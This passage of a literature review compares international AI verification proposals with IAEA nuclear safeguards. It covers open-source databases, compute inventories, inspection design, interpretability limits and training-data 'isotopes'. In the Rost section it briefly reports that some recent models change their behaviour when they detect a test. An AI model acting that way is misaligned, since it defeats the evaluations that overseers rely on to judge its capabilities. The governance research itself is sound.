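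Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems would be manageable if researchers first developed secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and if governments set up a limited verification system early, with enough legal flexibility to close its gaps when the political will arises.

The historical argument is persuasive about what states will tolerate, but it cannot show that the technology will work, and most of the unsolved technical problems are in the first preparation. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still expected that violators could get around the hardware-based layers until research made substantial progress. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, though it was unclear how effective these would be.

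An appendix to the 2023 study lists where the comparison fails. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and Baker sees "no obvious analogues for AI". Nuclear arms control also never had to verify anything from source code, computing hardware or a trained model. So Baker, though optimistic about learning from the IAEA, doesn't expect to borrow its analysis of material.

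### Krawec's survey of 24 tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in its roughly annual evaluation of each country, and discusses three of the tools at length. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The paper rates the counterparts by how complex they would be, whether they need international co-operation, who would be willing to adopt them and how long they would take. Many of the IAEA's tools rely on measuring nuclear material, and Krawec expects some of the others to be useful for AI sooner.

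Krawec rates an open-source database as the most feasible option. The IAEA's system searches news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media for nuclear keywords, and updates its collection twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. A public version for AI could collect model releases, patents and chip shipping data. Independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers.

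Voluntary reporting comes next, with medium feasibility. States can give the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as extra trade data, or report more often than once a year. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Krawec suggests adding summaries of computing use, incident reports and the results of safety tests. The company decides what to include, which is also the weakness of Kaplan's statement about Claude models.

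The third tool comes closest to nuclear accounting. A nuclear facility must submit an itemised list of its material, giving the type, quantity, form and location of each item. For AI, a data centre's operator would confidentially list its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers this sound in principle but rates its feasibility low, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. That obstacle is smaller in the EU, where the AI Office can already require documentation of the computing resources used for training.

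None of the three AI versions would measure a material or examine a trained model. The versions with higher ratings also tend to provide weaker evidence. A database of public reports is easy to build but can only suggest where to look, whereas a checked inventory would establish the maximum amount of computing a site could do. Krawec proposes combining sources, as the IAEA does when it compares a state's reports with inspection results and outside information. This helps most when the sources are independent, since a news article that repeats a company's announcement adds no new evidence.

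### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They were responding to technology leaders such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had cited the IAEA as an example. They argue mainly that non-proliferation works like an export cartel, in which a group of countries controls something that others need and cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description, but in their view nothing in AI does.

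Chips are AI's closest counterpart to nuclear material, because a handful of companies dominate their design and production. But Horowitz and Kahn expect this to be temporary, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and anyone can copy a trained model. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas acquiring even an old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. They would rather strengthen existing bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

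Baker views the same supply chain more favourably, noting that advanced chip production is more concentrated than uranium mining and processing. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since permanently keeping a technology from other countries requires a lasting monopoly, whereas a verifier checking a declaration of training compute only needs to know where the chips are and what they did.

This answers much of the objection, but two parts of it also apply to verification. A count of declared chips leaves out smuggled ones. And if efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a correct declaration of compute becomes a less reliable guide each year to what a model can do.

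Others object that nuclear technology has a clearer boundary between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium reprocessing, according to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and nearly 50 countries have nuclear energy arrangements with the United States that aim to prevent proliferation on this basis. AI has no such boundary, since the same chips and often the same model serve both purposes. However, Baker observes that nuclear inspectors also deal with equipment that has both civilian and military uses, including the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The objection is strongest against rules about what a model may be used for. It is weaker against limits on training compute, which apply whatever the model's purpose.

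Hatz defends the nuclear comparison more generally, arguing that it can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious policies thinkable even if the two technologies aren't closely alike. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and the same surely holds for transferring a method of measurement.

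### Physical measurement and the state of interpretability

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, raise the objection that bears most directly on trained models. They observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can independently check against objective standards.

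Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, although the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Fujimoto and Benz judge that its methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

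Rost (2026) makes a similar argument in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopic ratios and detect traces of nuclear material, but "AI capabilities have no equivalent". Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some recent models adjust their behaviour when they detect a test. An inspector with a radiation detector, by contrast, doesn't need to be as capable as the engineers who built the plant.

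The best reply is to measure something else, such as compute, which Fujimoto and Benz themselves describe as quantifiable and verifiable. They propose a system for monitoring its use in military AI. They hypothesize that compute tracks risk more closely in military systems than in general-purpose ones, but this remains to be tested. If the hypothesis is wrong, a verifier could confirm that a country had kept to its compute limit without learning whether the resulting system was dangerous.

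Both papers concern what a model might do, not how its developer trained it. Weights already provide evidence about some parts of a model's past, and outsiders can check that evidence. For example, anyone with two suitable sets of weights can repeat Zhu and colleagues' ancestry test and get the same *p*-value. The objection still applies to training compute, because no comparable test can determine it from the weights of a finished language model.

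### Inspection design based on past treaties

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, a group connected with Uppsala University, ask what kind of inspections an AI treaty would need. They leave open whether such a treaty is politically possible. They start from arms-control treaties, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 agreements from 1959 to 2015. Their proposal grew out of a research event in April 2026.

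In two-party treaties, the parties supplied the inspectors 95 percent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

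Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on these patterns to propose a new organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. It would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. Such reluctance could block inspections under the test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force. According to Baker, each inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

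The percentages describe what negotiators agreed to, not how well the inspections worked, so they support the design only indirectly. Automatic triggers would also need very accurate monitoring, because each false alarm would send inspectors into a company's data centre.

The group also identifies difficulties that the IAEA has not faced to the same degree. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would also have to revise its methods constantly, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The inspection rules for chemical weapons, by comparison, have largely held since 1997.

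### Isotopes as a metaphor

AI researchers have borrowed the word "isotope" for methods that test whether a developer trained a model on certain data. In *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022), a person adds a mark to some images before a developer collects them, then later shows the finished model images with that mark and images with a different one. If the model gives a particular label a significantly higher probability when the first mark is present, the marked images were probably in the training data. *Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (2025) looks for signs of particular training data in the output of AI systems whose weights are secret. Real isotopes provide information about a reactor's history because their ratios change in a known way as the reactor runs. Neither method uses a ratio that changes in a known way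 during training.

A literature search found no published comparison between isotope ratios in nuclear fuel and the weights of a trained model. The closest passage, by Rost, is about capabilities. Any such comparison therefore has to combine separate literatures on fuel, waste and reactor parts and on models and training records. Specialists in each field produced the individual findings, but no published study has tested the parallels between them.
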